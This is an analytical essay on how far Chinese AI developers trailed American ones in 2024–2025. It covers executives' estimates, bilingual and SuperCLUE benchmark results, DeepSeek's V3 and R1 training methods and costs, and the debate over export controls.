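On a podcast published on April 3, Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder and chairman, told Nicolai Tangen, who runs the Norwegian government's investment fund, that OpenAI and other American companies had leaped ahead of everybody else. *Alibaba Chief Says China AI 2 Years Behind US* (Recode China AI, 2024) quotes him as saying, "I think today we're probably two years behind the top models." *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'* (Le, 2024) quotes him as saying the less confident "possibly" instead of "probably".

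Tsai's estimate is clearer than most because he said "today", which shows that he was describing the current gap. He separately predicted that China could lag for a long time because everybody else was moving fast too. He did not name a Chinese model, an American model or a test.

Tsai's company had reasons both to play down the gap and to admit it. Alibaba sold access to its own language models, so it gained nothing from its chairman saying that better ones existed. But it had blamed American export controls when it cancelled the spin-off of its cloud business in November 2023, and a lag was less embarrassing if investors could attribute it to those controls rather than to Alibaba's engineers. Tsai said that the controls had "definitely affected" the company, but he thought Chinese companies had enough chips in stock to keep training large models for another 12 to 18 months. If he was right,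 a chip shortage threatened future models more than it explained the two-year gap.

### Liang Wenfeng on compute and imitation

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, thought that measuring the gap in years missed the main problem. DeepSeek belonged to his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and was still little known abroad. By early 2025 he had given only two interviews, both to the Chinese business publication Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In the first, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said he had set up a separate company to build the fund's language models because they had no direct connection with finance.

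The second interview appeared in July 2024 and is translated into English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. In it, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers would need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaknesses in model design and training might double the amount needed. Less efficient use of data might double it again, because a model that learns less from each text has to process more text.

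This estimate is more useful than most because it separates the causes of the gap and shows how they compound. A Chinese company that needed four times as much computation as an American rival and had half as many chips would be eight times worse off. Liang said bans on shipments of advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and money never had been. Outsiders suspected the company had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, while ChinaTalk cited an analyst's guess of more than 50,000 newer ones.

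Liang's fourfold handicap in compute can be converted into time by assuming a rate at which developers reduce the compute needed for the same result. A factor of four is two halvings, so if the requirement halves every six to twelve months, a Chinese developer with this handicap is one to two years behind in technique. Liang did not make this conversion, but later in the interview he mentioned the same figure. He remarked that people often said Chinese AI was one or two years behind the United States, but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", and that unless this changed, China would always be a follower.

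Liang said habit held Chinese companies back more than a lack of money did. They had spent 30 years profiting from other people's inventions and had waited for better hardware and software to arrive every 18 months. In his view, they had enough capital to do original work but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for it. Ding had made a similar argument about commercial targets, but Liang's carries more weight because he ran a Chinese laboratory. When Waves asked why one of DeepSeek's models had surprised Silicon Valley that May, Liang replied that such innovations were quite ordinary in the United States. He thought Americans were surprised because a Chinese company had produced one.

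Liang also had a company to promote. DeepSeek specialised in new model designs that needed less computing power, so he was describing a problem that he claimed to be solving. He introduced his round factors of two with "might" and gave no measurements. He may have changed his mind since. Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting at which he attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing resources. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine, and because he was raising money, he had a reason to stress a shortage that investment could reduce.

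Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, seemed to say the opposite of Liang in December 2024. He claimed to have beaten GPT-4 with only 2,000 processors and just over $3 million spent on pre-training, according to *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* (Cheung, 2024), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Lee put this at less than 2% of the resources OpenAI typically used.

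Yet Lee and Liang could both be right, because they were making different comparisons. Lee compared his company's latest model with one that OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. By then developers, including American laboratories, had learned how to build such a model more cheaply. Liang compared the best Chinese methods with the best foreign methods at the time. A company can match an old model for very little money and still need four times as much compute as its rival to build a new one.

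### The same models in two languages

None of these men referred to a benchmark, although Chinese researchers had published several by then. Zhenhui Jiang's group at the University of Hong Kong's business school tested leading models in Chinese in January 2024 and in English in February. The bilingual study by Li, Jiang and Liu, in which Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4 came first in Chinese and fifth in English, was evidently based on these tests. The group explained the difference in rank in its original reports.

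*中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (蒋, 李 and 苗, 2024) reports a Chinese-language test of 14 models on more than 1,700 questions. At least three people with a master's degree or higher marked each open-ended answer on a seven-point scale. Nine professionals in mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States proposed weights for each kind of ability, which averaged 40.56% for using language, 32.22% for subject exams and 27.22% for safety. The English-language report, *英文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (蒋, 苗 and 李, 2024), used the same weights with new questions and 16 models.

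| Model | Using Chinese | Exams in Chinese | Safety in Chinese | Overall in Chinese | Place in Chinese | Place in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie-Bot 4 (Baidu) | 80.03 | 73.07 | 68.25 | 74.58 | 1st | 5th |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.59 | 67.82 | 67.25 | 73.66 | 2nd | 1st |
| Tongyi Qianwen 2 (Alibaba) | 75.22 | 77.19 | 64.64 | 72.97 | 3rd | 8th or 9th |
| GPT-4 | 80.60 | 65.79 | 59.00 | 69.95 | 4th | 4th |
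| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.96 | 33.17 | 62.72 | 57.35 | 10th | 7th |

Alibaba's model shows the effect of language best. It led GPT-3.5 Turbo by almost 16 points in Chinese but was slightly behind in English. Part of its lead in Chinese may be an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 26% of the school-level questions correctly and 41% of the harder university questions, whereas most models did better on the school questions.

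Ernie's first place depended on those school questions. The exam score averages a school-level part, where Ernie beat GPT-4 Turbo by 8.4 points, and a university-level part, where it led by 2.1. If only the university part had counted, GPT-4 Turbo would have come first overall by a tenth of a point. 蒋 and colleagues suggested that Chinese models had an advantage because some questions in subjects such as geography and history had a Chinese background. But Ernie led GPT-4 Turbo by only one point in school geography and eight in history. Its largest lead was 23 points in chemistry, which is the same in every country. Familiarity with Chinese exam papers would explain that lead better than knowledge of China. A marking mistake could also explain it, because GPT-4 Turbo's percentages in chemistry and mathematics don't fit the number of questions used to score the other models.

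The group did not treat Ernie's narrow win as decisive either, and placed Ernie, GPT-4 Turbo and Tongyi Qianwen 2 together in its top tier, partly because a statistical test found small differences between some models insignificant. Chinese and American models also led on different tasks. Ernie and Tongyi Qianwen were the only models that could follow the strict patterns of Song-dynasty lyrics. OpenAI's three models took the first three places for playing a role or responding to an imagined situation, even in Chinese.

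The group got a very different ranking from an AI judge, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained to choose the better of two answers. After comparing more than 19,000 pairs, this judge rated GPT-4 Turbo 351 points above Ernie. On the usual rating formula, that gap gives GPT-4 Turbo an expected score of about 88% against Ernie. The judge also ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above GPT-4, and the researchers suspected that it still favoured answers like its own. Their human markers are the better guide, but many Chinese rankings, including SuperCLUE, relied on AI judges because people were slow and expensive.

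In English, GPT-4 Turbo was the only model to score above 80 overall. Ernie scored between 73 and 78, as did GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Several Chinese models mixed Chinese words into their English answers, and MiniMax's sometimes answered entirely in Chinese. 蒋 and colleagues concluded that these models generally understood the questions but were weak at writing the answers. This would be a nuisance for foreign users, but it would not mean the models were unable to reason.

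The results are hard to reconcile with Tsai's estimate that China was two years behind. In April 2022, two years before he spoke, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so a country that far behind should have had no model as good as GPT-3.5. But Alibaba's own model was close to GPT-3.5 Turbo in English and well ahead of it in Chinese. Baidu presented Ernie 4.0 seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Hong Kong group judged the two comparable in English, although Ernie was at least six points behind in the exams. Tsai may have been thinking of unreleased American models or of what his engineers told him, but the published evidence suggests a lag closer to one year than two.

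The results also depend heavily on which Chinese model one chooses. The Beijing academy's AquilaChat came 13th of 14 in Chinese, and in English it answered 26.5% of the four-option exam questions correctly, about the same as guessing. It had only seven billion parameters, so it was hardly the best model the academy could have built. Still, an official who judged Chinese AI by AquilaChat, from the laboratory that Li Qiang visited, would have reached a more pessimistic conclusion than one who tried Ernie.

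By September, Jiang and his colleague Jiaxin Li thought the United States had "a clear advantage" in developing new fundamental technologies, while Chinese developers concentrated on the local language and practical uses. Their paper for HKU Business School, *China-U.S. Competition in Large Language Models*, did not estimate the gap in months. Their view was close to Liang's, and their scores don't contradict it, because a benchmark measures how good a model is, not who invented its methods.

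### SuperCLUE's shrinking gap

SuperCLUE published results often enough for people to follow the gap over time. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it had changed a good deal by April 2024. By then it tested 32 models on 2,194 questions, all in Chinese, according to *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* in Ding's ChinAI newsletter. The topics included coding, logic, role-play and safety. Four AI models, including GPT-4 Turbo, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

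SuperCLUE's team compared the judges' scores with Chatbot Arena's ratings and found a high correlation. The team also reviewed 100 questions by hand and put the judges' average reliability at 93.8%. These checks show that SuperCLUE could tell a good model from a bad one. They are weaker evidence about small differences at the top, because 32 models of very unequal ability can produce a high correlation even if the order of the best few is wrong. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 Turbo was marking its own answers.

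In that April edition, GPT-4 Turbo scored more than four points higher than Ernie 4.0 and Baichuan3, the leading model from the start-up Baichuan. Ding called this a significant gap, especially because the test was in Chinese. ITIF's six-point gap, from the same edition, is based on an earlier, higher-scoring version of GPT-4 Turbo.

Within weeks the Chinese company SenseTime claimed the lead, announcing that SuperCLUE had given its SenseChat V5 a score of 80.03, against 79.13 for the January version of GPT-4 Turbo. According to *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, an article on a Taiwanese technology site, the model was still far behind GPT-4 at writing code. Any overall lead was brief, because OpenAI's GPT-4o was ahead in June.

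That summer Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came third, behind GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a ranking that tested models in Chinese. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that it ranked third "globally" (Jiang, in *Alibaba’s AI model outperforms Chinese rivals, ranks just behind OpenAI, Anthropic*). The ranking did include foreign models, but the Hong Kong results had shown that an Alibaba model could do much worse when tested in another language.

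SuperCLUE reported in October 2024 that the best Chinese model had trailed the best foreign one by 30.12% in May 2023 but by only 1.29% in August 2024. Ding summarised the report in ChinAI's *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*. In the summer of 2024, Liang was still repeating the common view that China was one or two years behind.

There are several reasons for such a large difference. SuperCLUE tested models only in Chinese. It had changed its questions and scoring since 2023, so the 30% and 1% figures came from different tests. It averaged many kinds of task, including some on which almost every good model did well. Liang was also talking about efficiency, whereas a score gap shrinks whenever the leader goes some months without a big improvement, even if the follower's methods remain less efficient. The narrowing was probably real, since the best Chinese model had overtaken GPT-4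 between April and June. But a gap of 1.29% was too small for this method to measure reliably, and it did not mean that China was only days behind.

The October report was also relevant to the complaint about Llama. On Chinese prompts, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5 outscored Meta's best models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68.90 points, 2.34 below the average of the world's five best closed models. Seven months after the briefing to Li Qiang, Chinese developers no longer had to build on an American open-weight model, at least for work in Chinese.

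### The effect of o1-preview

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for good results and adjusts it to produce more of them. OpenAI had also used a form of it for ChatGPT, and once again no one could have foreseen the new model from parameter counts.

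OpenAI's announcement focused on the full o1, which OpenAI said ranked among the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. Independent results for the preview were more mixed. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* gives the model 134 on the capabilities index, against 128 for GPT-4o and 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It answered 82% of a set of hard mathematics problems correctly, while the other two got just over 50%. On a mock version of the olympiad qualifier, it scored 31% and they scored 6% and 7%. On SimpleBench, a test of conceptual reasoning, it scored 42% and Claude 28%. But on a set of graduate-level science questions it scored 50%, slightly below Claude's 54%.

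SuperCLUE's gap widened to 8.19% after OpenAI released o1. The Jamestown Foundation article dates that figure to August 2024, which is impossible because o1 was not yet out. ChinAI's summary of the same SuperCLUE report gives 1.29% for August and places the rise to about 8% after o1's release, so the 8.19% figure belongs to the October edition. The release reversed about a quarter of the narrowing that SuperCLUE had reported over the previous 15 months.

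The average again covered very different results, some of which appear below.

| October 2024 results, in Chinese | Best foreign score | Best Chinese score | Foreign lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and knowledge | 77.10 (GPT-4o) | 76.96 | 0.14 |
| Hard tasks | 64.89 (o1-preview) | 51.09 (GLM-4-Plus) | 13.80 |
| Models of up to about ten billion parameters | 55.48 (Gemma 2) | 60.61 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −5.13 |

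The hard tasks required several steps of reasoning or following complicated instructions exactly. In one, a company wants as many people as possible at a conference without exceeding its budget, but the rent per square metre rises with attendance. The model has to turn this into equations and solve them by a specified method. Cheung wrote that Chinese models often missed a step in such problems. They were also behind in writing code and in tasks that combined text with images.

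Someone who wanted a chatbot to discuss Chinese history could therefore have concluded in October that the two countries were level. Someone who wanted a model for mathematics or research would have seen a gap of almost 14 points, and a Chinese company that needed a small model to run on a phone would have preferred a Chinese one. Cheung rightly concluded that leadership depended on what people chose to measure, but some measures are more relevant than others to a given purpose. The hard tasks mattered most to anyone worried about the most capable systems, including the American officials behind the export controls, and the United States still had a clear lead on those tasks in the Chinese-language test.

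The size of that lead in points is a poor guide to how long China needed to catch up. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview came out, and R1 scores about five points higher than o1-preview on Epoch AI's index. By then OpenAI had announced o3. The Hong Kong group tested more than 30 models available by August 2025, again in Chinese, and found that American models led overall in advanced reasoning (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2025), in *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告*).

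## DeepSeek and the American reassessment, November 2024 to mid-2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the language model R1 on January 20, 2025, and investors sold American technology shares in response later that month. Fortune (2026) wrote that tech stocks lost $1 trillion in value at one point, as investors revised their view of how much money it took to train and run AI. Part of the shock was a reported training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure on December 26, about a month before the shares fell, in a paper about an earlier model.

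### From V2 to R1

R1 was the latest of several models that DeepSeek had released since May 2024. The table gives the main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2, and Chinese developers begin a price war |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website |
| December 25, 2024 | The weights of V3 appear online without an announcement |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek announces V3 and publishes the paper with the cost figure |
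| January 15, 2025 | DeepSeek launches its app |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights |
| January 24, 2025 | R1 shares first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking |
| Late January 2025 | American technology shares fall |

V2 had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion of them on each word, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-V3 emerges as China's most powerful open-source language model to date*. It was a mixture-of-experts model, like Wu Dao 2.0, but DeepSeek divided it into smaller sub-networks and had some of them process every word. Language models store calculations about earlier words as they write, and V2 compressed these to save memory. ChinaTalk wrote that these designs set off the price war by making the model so cheap to run. In July, Yu (2024), in *Unveiling DeepSeek*, called the company perhaps the most unassuming of China's seven large-model start-ups.

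On November 20, DeepSeek claimed that R1-Lite-Preview matched OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. OpenAI had released o1-preview ten weeks earlier. A forum post written the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged the Chinese model stronger at mathematics, similar at coding and weaker at other tasks. The writer had thought that Chinese companies were at least a year behind the frontier, and added, "now I don't know what to think". The post also warned that Chinese companies gamed benchmarks more than the leading Western ones, although DeepSeek had not done much of this in the past.

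DeepSeek released V3 in Christmas week. Willison wrote on his software blog, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, that the undocumented release looked "very significant", and reported that another developer had already tested V3 on a coding leaderboard, where it scored 48.4% and came second to o1. The next day, DeepSeek (2024) announced the model, SiliconANGLE covered it in *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024), and Willison (2024) quoted from the V3 paper in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*.

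The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also disclosed that DeepSeek had improved V3's reasoning by distilling from one of the "DeepSeek R1 series models". A careful reader could therefore tell in December that DeepSeek had a stronger reasoning model that it had not yet released.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 and an experimental companion, R1-Zero, from the base version of V3, which could continue a text but had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

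For R1-Zero they used reinforcement learning alone, on questions whose answers a program could check. A mathematics problem had a known final answer, and a piece of code had to pass a set of tests. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The program rewarded an attempt for reaching the right answer and for setting out its working in the required format, and then compared the 16 attempts with one another:

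A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward for one attempt and A is its "advantage". Training makes an attempt's text more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, but limits how far one step can change the model.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all of them follow the format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already sometimes solves hard problems. V3 was good enough to start with, as it solved 15.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students. After 10,400 training steps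 and about 5.3 million attempts, the model solved 77.9%.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to lay out a solution or scoring its intermediate steps. Its answers grew much longer during training because attempts that included checking and starting again succeeded more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues described this behaviour as emerging by itself. They also acknowledged that V3's training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have mostly taught the model to use methods already present in that data.

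R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. The team therefore began training R1 on thousands of readable solutions, most of them rewritten from R1-Zero's output. They then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. In the last steps, other models scored R1's answers for helpfulness and safety. The team kept this part short because a model trained for too long on such scores learns to raise them without giving better answers.

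These additions barely improved the model's mathematics but made it a chatbot that the public would want to use. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, two points more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, R1 scored 87.6, up from R1-Zero's 24.7.

In 2023, Ding found no Chinese model trained with human feedback, at least ten months after OpenAI introduced the method. But DeepSeek had a working preview of a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's, and it then published a detailed explanation of how to build one, which OpenAI had described only in outline.

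### R1's scores against o1

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 with the words "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". The table lists all ten tests for which Guo and colleagues reported an o1 score. The scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses a chess-style rating, and DROP, which gives partial credit.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 | 36.2 |
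| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 | 39.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 | 42.0 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 2,029 | 2,061 | 1,134 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
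| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 | 49.6 |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24.9 |

Each model led on five tests, but o1's leads were larger. R1 never led by more than 2.5 points, while o1 led by 8.4 points at editing code and almost 17 at recalling facts. Further down in its announcement, DeepSeek limited its claim of parity to "math, code, and reasoning tasks", and the scores support that narrower claim fairly well.

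The comparison has two weaknesses. DeepSeek ran R1 itself but copied o1's scores from official reports because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. The testing conditions may therefore have differed. R1 may also have seen some of the questions during training. The team deleted any training text that shared a sequence of ten words with a test, including about six million passages of mathematics, but acknowledged that this method can't detect paraphrased questions. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3's training data ended is a cleaner test. R1 scored 78.8% on it and V3 scored 43.2%, so most of the improvement was real. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini scored 67.6%, and the paper has no result for o1.

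Votes by Chatbot Arena users provided a check that DeepSeek did not control. By January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in the site's rankings, adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. The votes show that R1's strengths extended beyond examinations.

R1 had caught up with the best model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI already had a better one. When DeepSeek released R1, The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had recently introduced o3 and suggested that DeepSeek's next model might close the gap.

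It is also unclear how much of R1's ability came from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues wrote that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by those models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. They said they had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of pre-training. Any developer who collects recent web pages will pick up some of ChatGPT's writing, so its presence alone doesn't show that DeepSeek set out to copy the model.

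### What the $5.6 million covered

In the V3 paper, DeepSeek calculated the training cost by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours it had used on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gave $5.576 million. Pre-training accounted for 96% of that. Most of the rest went on teaching the model to handle longer documents, and $10,000 went on turning it into an assistant.

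The figure is an estimate of rent for the final training run. According to the same paragraph of the paper, it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design and data. It doesn't include salaries either. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and pre-training took less than two months. At the same $2 an hour per chip, renting that cluster for a year would cost about $36 million, more than six times the published figure, and the company had other chips too.

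The figure seems plausible for what it covers. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Over the reported hours of pre-training, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, well within the H800's capacity.

People who treated $5.6 million as the price of the whole project made V3 look far cheaper than it was. More than a year later, Fortune still wrote that DeepSeek had trained V3 on "$5.6 million worth of processors", which confuses the cost of renting the chips for two months with the price of buying them. Comparing the figure with an American company's annual budget is also misleading, because that budget covers staff, failed experiments, data centres and service to customers.

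V3's final training run was still cheap compared with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The newsletter *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* noted that V3 took less than a tenth of the chip time and outperformed Llama. The mixture-of-experts design explains most of the saving, since Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters on every word and V3 used about one-eleventh as many. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called the sum "a joke of a budget", which was fair as a comparison of final runs.

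People who said in January that R1 cost under $6 million were repeating the estimate for V3. A revised version of the R1 paper put R1's additional training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about 5% of what V3 had needed. Adding V3's estimated cost gives about $5.9 million, so "under $6 million" is also true of the two final runs together.

### The month between V3 and the market fall

If the cost figure alone had alarmed investors, they should have reacted in December. The Christmas holiday might explain only a few days of the delay. Trade publications reported on V3 immediately and developers could download it, so lack of coverage is also a poor explanation. But most early readers were programmers, and a technical paper with a table of chip-hours could easily have taken weeks to reach managers of large investment funds.

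R1 itself probably made more difference. V3 matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and a cheap copy of an older product poses little threat to the companies that make new ones. R1 came out about five weeks after the version of o1 in DeepSeek's comparison, and matched it on the kind of problem for which OpenAI charged most. VentureBeat reported that o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, against $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, which made o1 about 27 times as expensive. DeepSeek may have sold R1 at a loss to win customers, so the price doesn't show what R1 cost to run. But the low price made the low training cost more believable, and it affected every business that was paying for o1.

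The public could also try R1 more easily than the earlier models. DeepSeek had launched its app five days before, so anyone with a phone could give R1 a problem and watch it write out its reasoning. Ordinary people in China had similarly judged ChatGPT by using it in 2023. Easier access can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Lite-Preview had been free to use on DeepSeek's website since November and also showed its reasoning. The app and R1 arrived in the same week, so their effects are impossible to separate.

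Some scepticism was reasonable too. Baidu and iFlytek had repeatedly claimed to match OpenAI based on tests they had chosen, and the forum writer of November was thinking of this. DeepSeek's open weights let outsiders check its claims, but checking took time. By the last week of January, Chatbot Arena had also published its result for R1.

Eric Schmidt changed his mind two days before R1-Lite-Preview appeared. R1 led the general public and stock market investors to a view that he and some developers already held.

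The fall in share prices is also weak evidence of what Americans believed about China's position. In Fortune's account, investors were revising their estimates of how much money AI required. A cheap model from an unknown company in California might have frightened them just as much. Investors may also have misjudged how much money AI would need, and the market eventually recovered. On January 28, Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst named Wang, who expected AI models to become more demanding and to keep needing large amounts of expensive computing power.

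Another analyst in the same article, Deepika Giri of the research company IDC, saw a political motive. She said that with a new president in Washington and huge American investments in AI infrastructure on the way, China needed to reinforce its position in global technology. She also said it was hard to tell whether DeepSeek had timed the release for the Chinese New Year. The company had promised in November to publish its reasoning model soon, which is enough to explain a release in January.

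### What R1 implied about export controls

Both sides of the debate over export controls could cite R1. Opponents could say that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had matched the best model OpenAI was selling despite more than two years of restrictions. Supporters could reply that the company had used American chips bought before the rules were tightened, and that its work showed how much such chips mattered.

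Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for China. It was legal to export until the Commerce Department tightened its first rule in October 2023, so if DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, it did so before then. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first rule was too weak, as the department had already decided. The tightened rule was 15 months old when R1 appeared, and it had barely affected companies with a stock of older chips.

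The V3 paper contains strong evidence for the opponents. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its sub-networks over many chips that constantly exchange data, so slow links leave the chips idle. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moved the data while the chips were busy with other calculations, and they reported that this hid nearly all of the delay. They also did much of the arithmetic with less precise, eight-bit numbers, which saved time and memory. Good programming removed most of the handicap the American rule had imposed, but it can't help a company that has no chips.

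The supporters argue that R1 still took a great deal of computing. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which had needed about ten times as much computing as GPT-3. Guo and colleagues listed "sufficient computational resources" among their method's requirements, along with hard questions and a reliable way to check answers. A reasoning model also takes a lot of computing to run, because it writes thousands of words before it answers. Liang Wenfeng had said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on chips rather than money, and he was better placed to know than the commentators who declared the ban harmless.

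Gains in efficiency limit what this argument can prove. V3 outperformed GPT-4, a model 21 months older, with far less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls that quickly, a country with restricted chip supplies will still reach each level, but later. R1 disproved the claim that the export controls would keep Chinese companies from building models as good as those on sale in America. It is compatible with the more modest claim that the controls slowed those companies down. Measuring the delay would require knowing what DeepSeek could have built with unlimited chips, and outsiders could not even agree on how many it had. The two papers establish only that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and tested its methods for R1 on some older A100s.

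### Reactions in China

DeepSeek presented its models as part of a contest between open and closed models rather than as a national victory. The introduction to the V3 paper lists Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models alongside DeepSeek's own as efforts to close the gap with closed models, which put Meta on DeepSeek's side. The R1 paper acknowledges that the model used tools such as search engines and calculators badly or not at all, and that it was hardly better than V3 at software engineering. It also cautions that R1's fluent, first-person reasoning mainly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and doesn't show human-like intelligence.

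State companies took up the model quickly. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a consultancy's study of Chinese AI products, reports that State Grid, the national electricity company, announced plans to improve its own Guangming model by distillation from DeepSeek as soon as DeepSeek came out. In February 2025 Premier Li Qiang urged the big state enterprises to spend much more on AI and to experiment with it, though Trivium does not say that R1 prompted him. Eleven months earlier, Li had seen slides with a complaint that Chinese developers depended on Meta's Llama, and now State Grid planned to learn from a Chinese model instead.

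In September 2025, Huang Ping, a scholar of innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, looked back on DeepSeek's effect on foreign opinion. In Sinification's translation of his essay, *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he says that before DeepSeek few people abroad had thought China could compete with the United States, and that DeepSeek's rise had forced Americans to face up to China's strength. This overstates the surprise. American opinion is better described as having swung back, since Schmidt and Allison had called China a full-spectrum competitor in 2020.

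Huang thought the United States had gone from being a generation ahead to being better within the same generation. He wrote that American companies kept a clear overall lead in general-purpose models and that China could not easily overtake them in the short term. He dated the new stage from DeepSeek's V2, which he thought had equalled the best closed models and beaten them in some areas. SuperCLUE's June 2024 test doesn't support this, since GPT-4o beat DeepSeek by five points, even in Chinese.

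He also warned his compatriots against "blind" confidence. After recent successes in chips, language models and other fields, he said, some Chinese experts believed that China could now support a separate technological system. Huang's team had spent two years visiting laboratories and companies in southern China and in the region around Shanghai, which includes DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou. The people they met there rated the country's technology much lower than the public did, and placed most industries at a medium level. But a survey of many industries can't show how good the country's best language model was, because one company could be exceptional even if most were average.

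Huang thought Chinese companies were weak at making original breakthroughs, which he called going from 0 to 1, and strong at developing and selling existing ideas, which he called going from 1 to 10. He advised the government not to spend heavily on basic research. Liang had also complained of imitation, but he wanted Chinese companies to overcome it. DeepSeek's models partly support both views. R1 entered a field that OpenAI had opened with o1, but DeepSeek itself invented V2's memory-saving design.

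### Signals before R1

Trivium argued that foreigners could have learned more about China's AI industry from public records. Chinese law requires companies to register generative AI tools that could affect the public, and the internet regulator publishes the records. Trivium combined them in one spreadsheet and counted 3,739 tools by April 2025, with 250 to 300 added each month. At that rate, the records would have listed between 2,800 and 3,000 tools in January.

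Someone searching the registry would not have been led to DeepSeek, which had only three entries, as did the start-up Moonshot AI. Alibaba had 66, Tencent 52 and the games company NetEase 37. According to Trivium, the count mostly reflects how many apps and subsidiaries a company has. Trivium narrowed the field to companies that offer their tools to other developers, because such companies are more likely to do advanced work, but about 650 remained. Nearly a thousand tools were labelled large models, and Trivium suspected that most were lightly altered copies of models such as Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek's.

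Trivium cited the registry to argue that, with so many Chinese companies competing to build basic models, DeepSeek was "more of an inevitability than an anomaly". Robin Li had called the same crowd of models a waste of resources. Trivium's view looks better after R1, but it is easier to call a success inevitable in hindsight. Most of the 650 did not match o1, and a list of registrations can't show that one of the companies was bound to do so.

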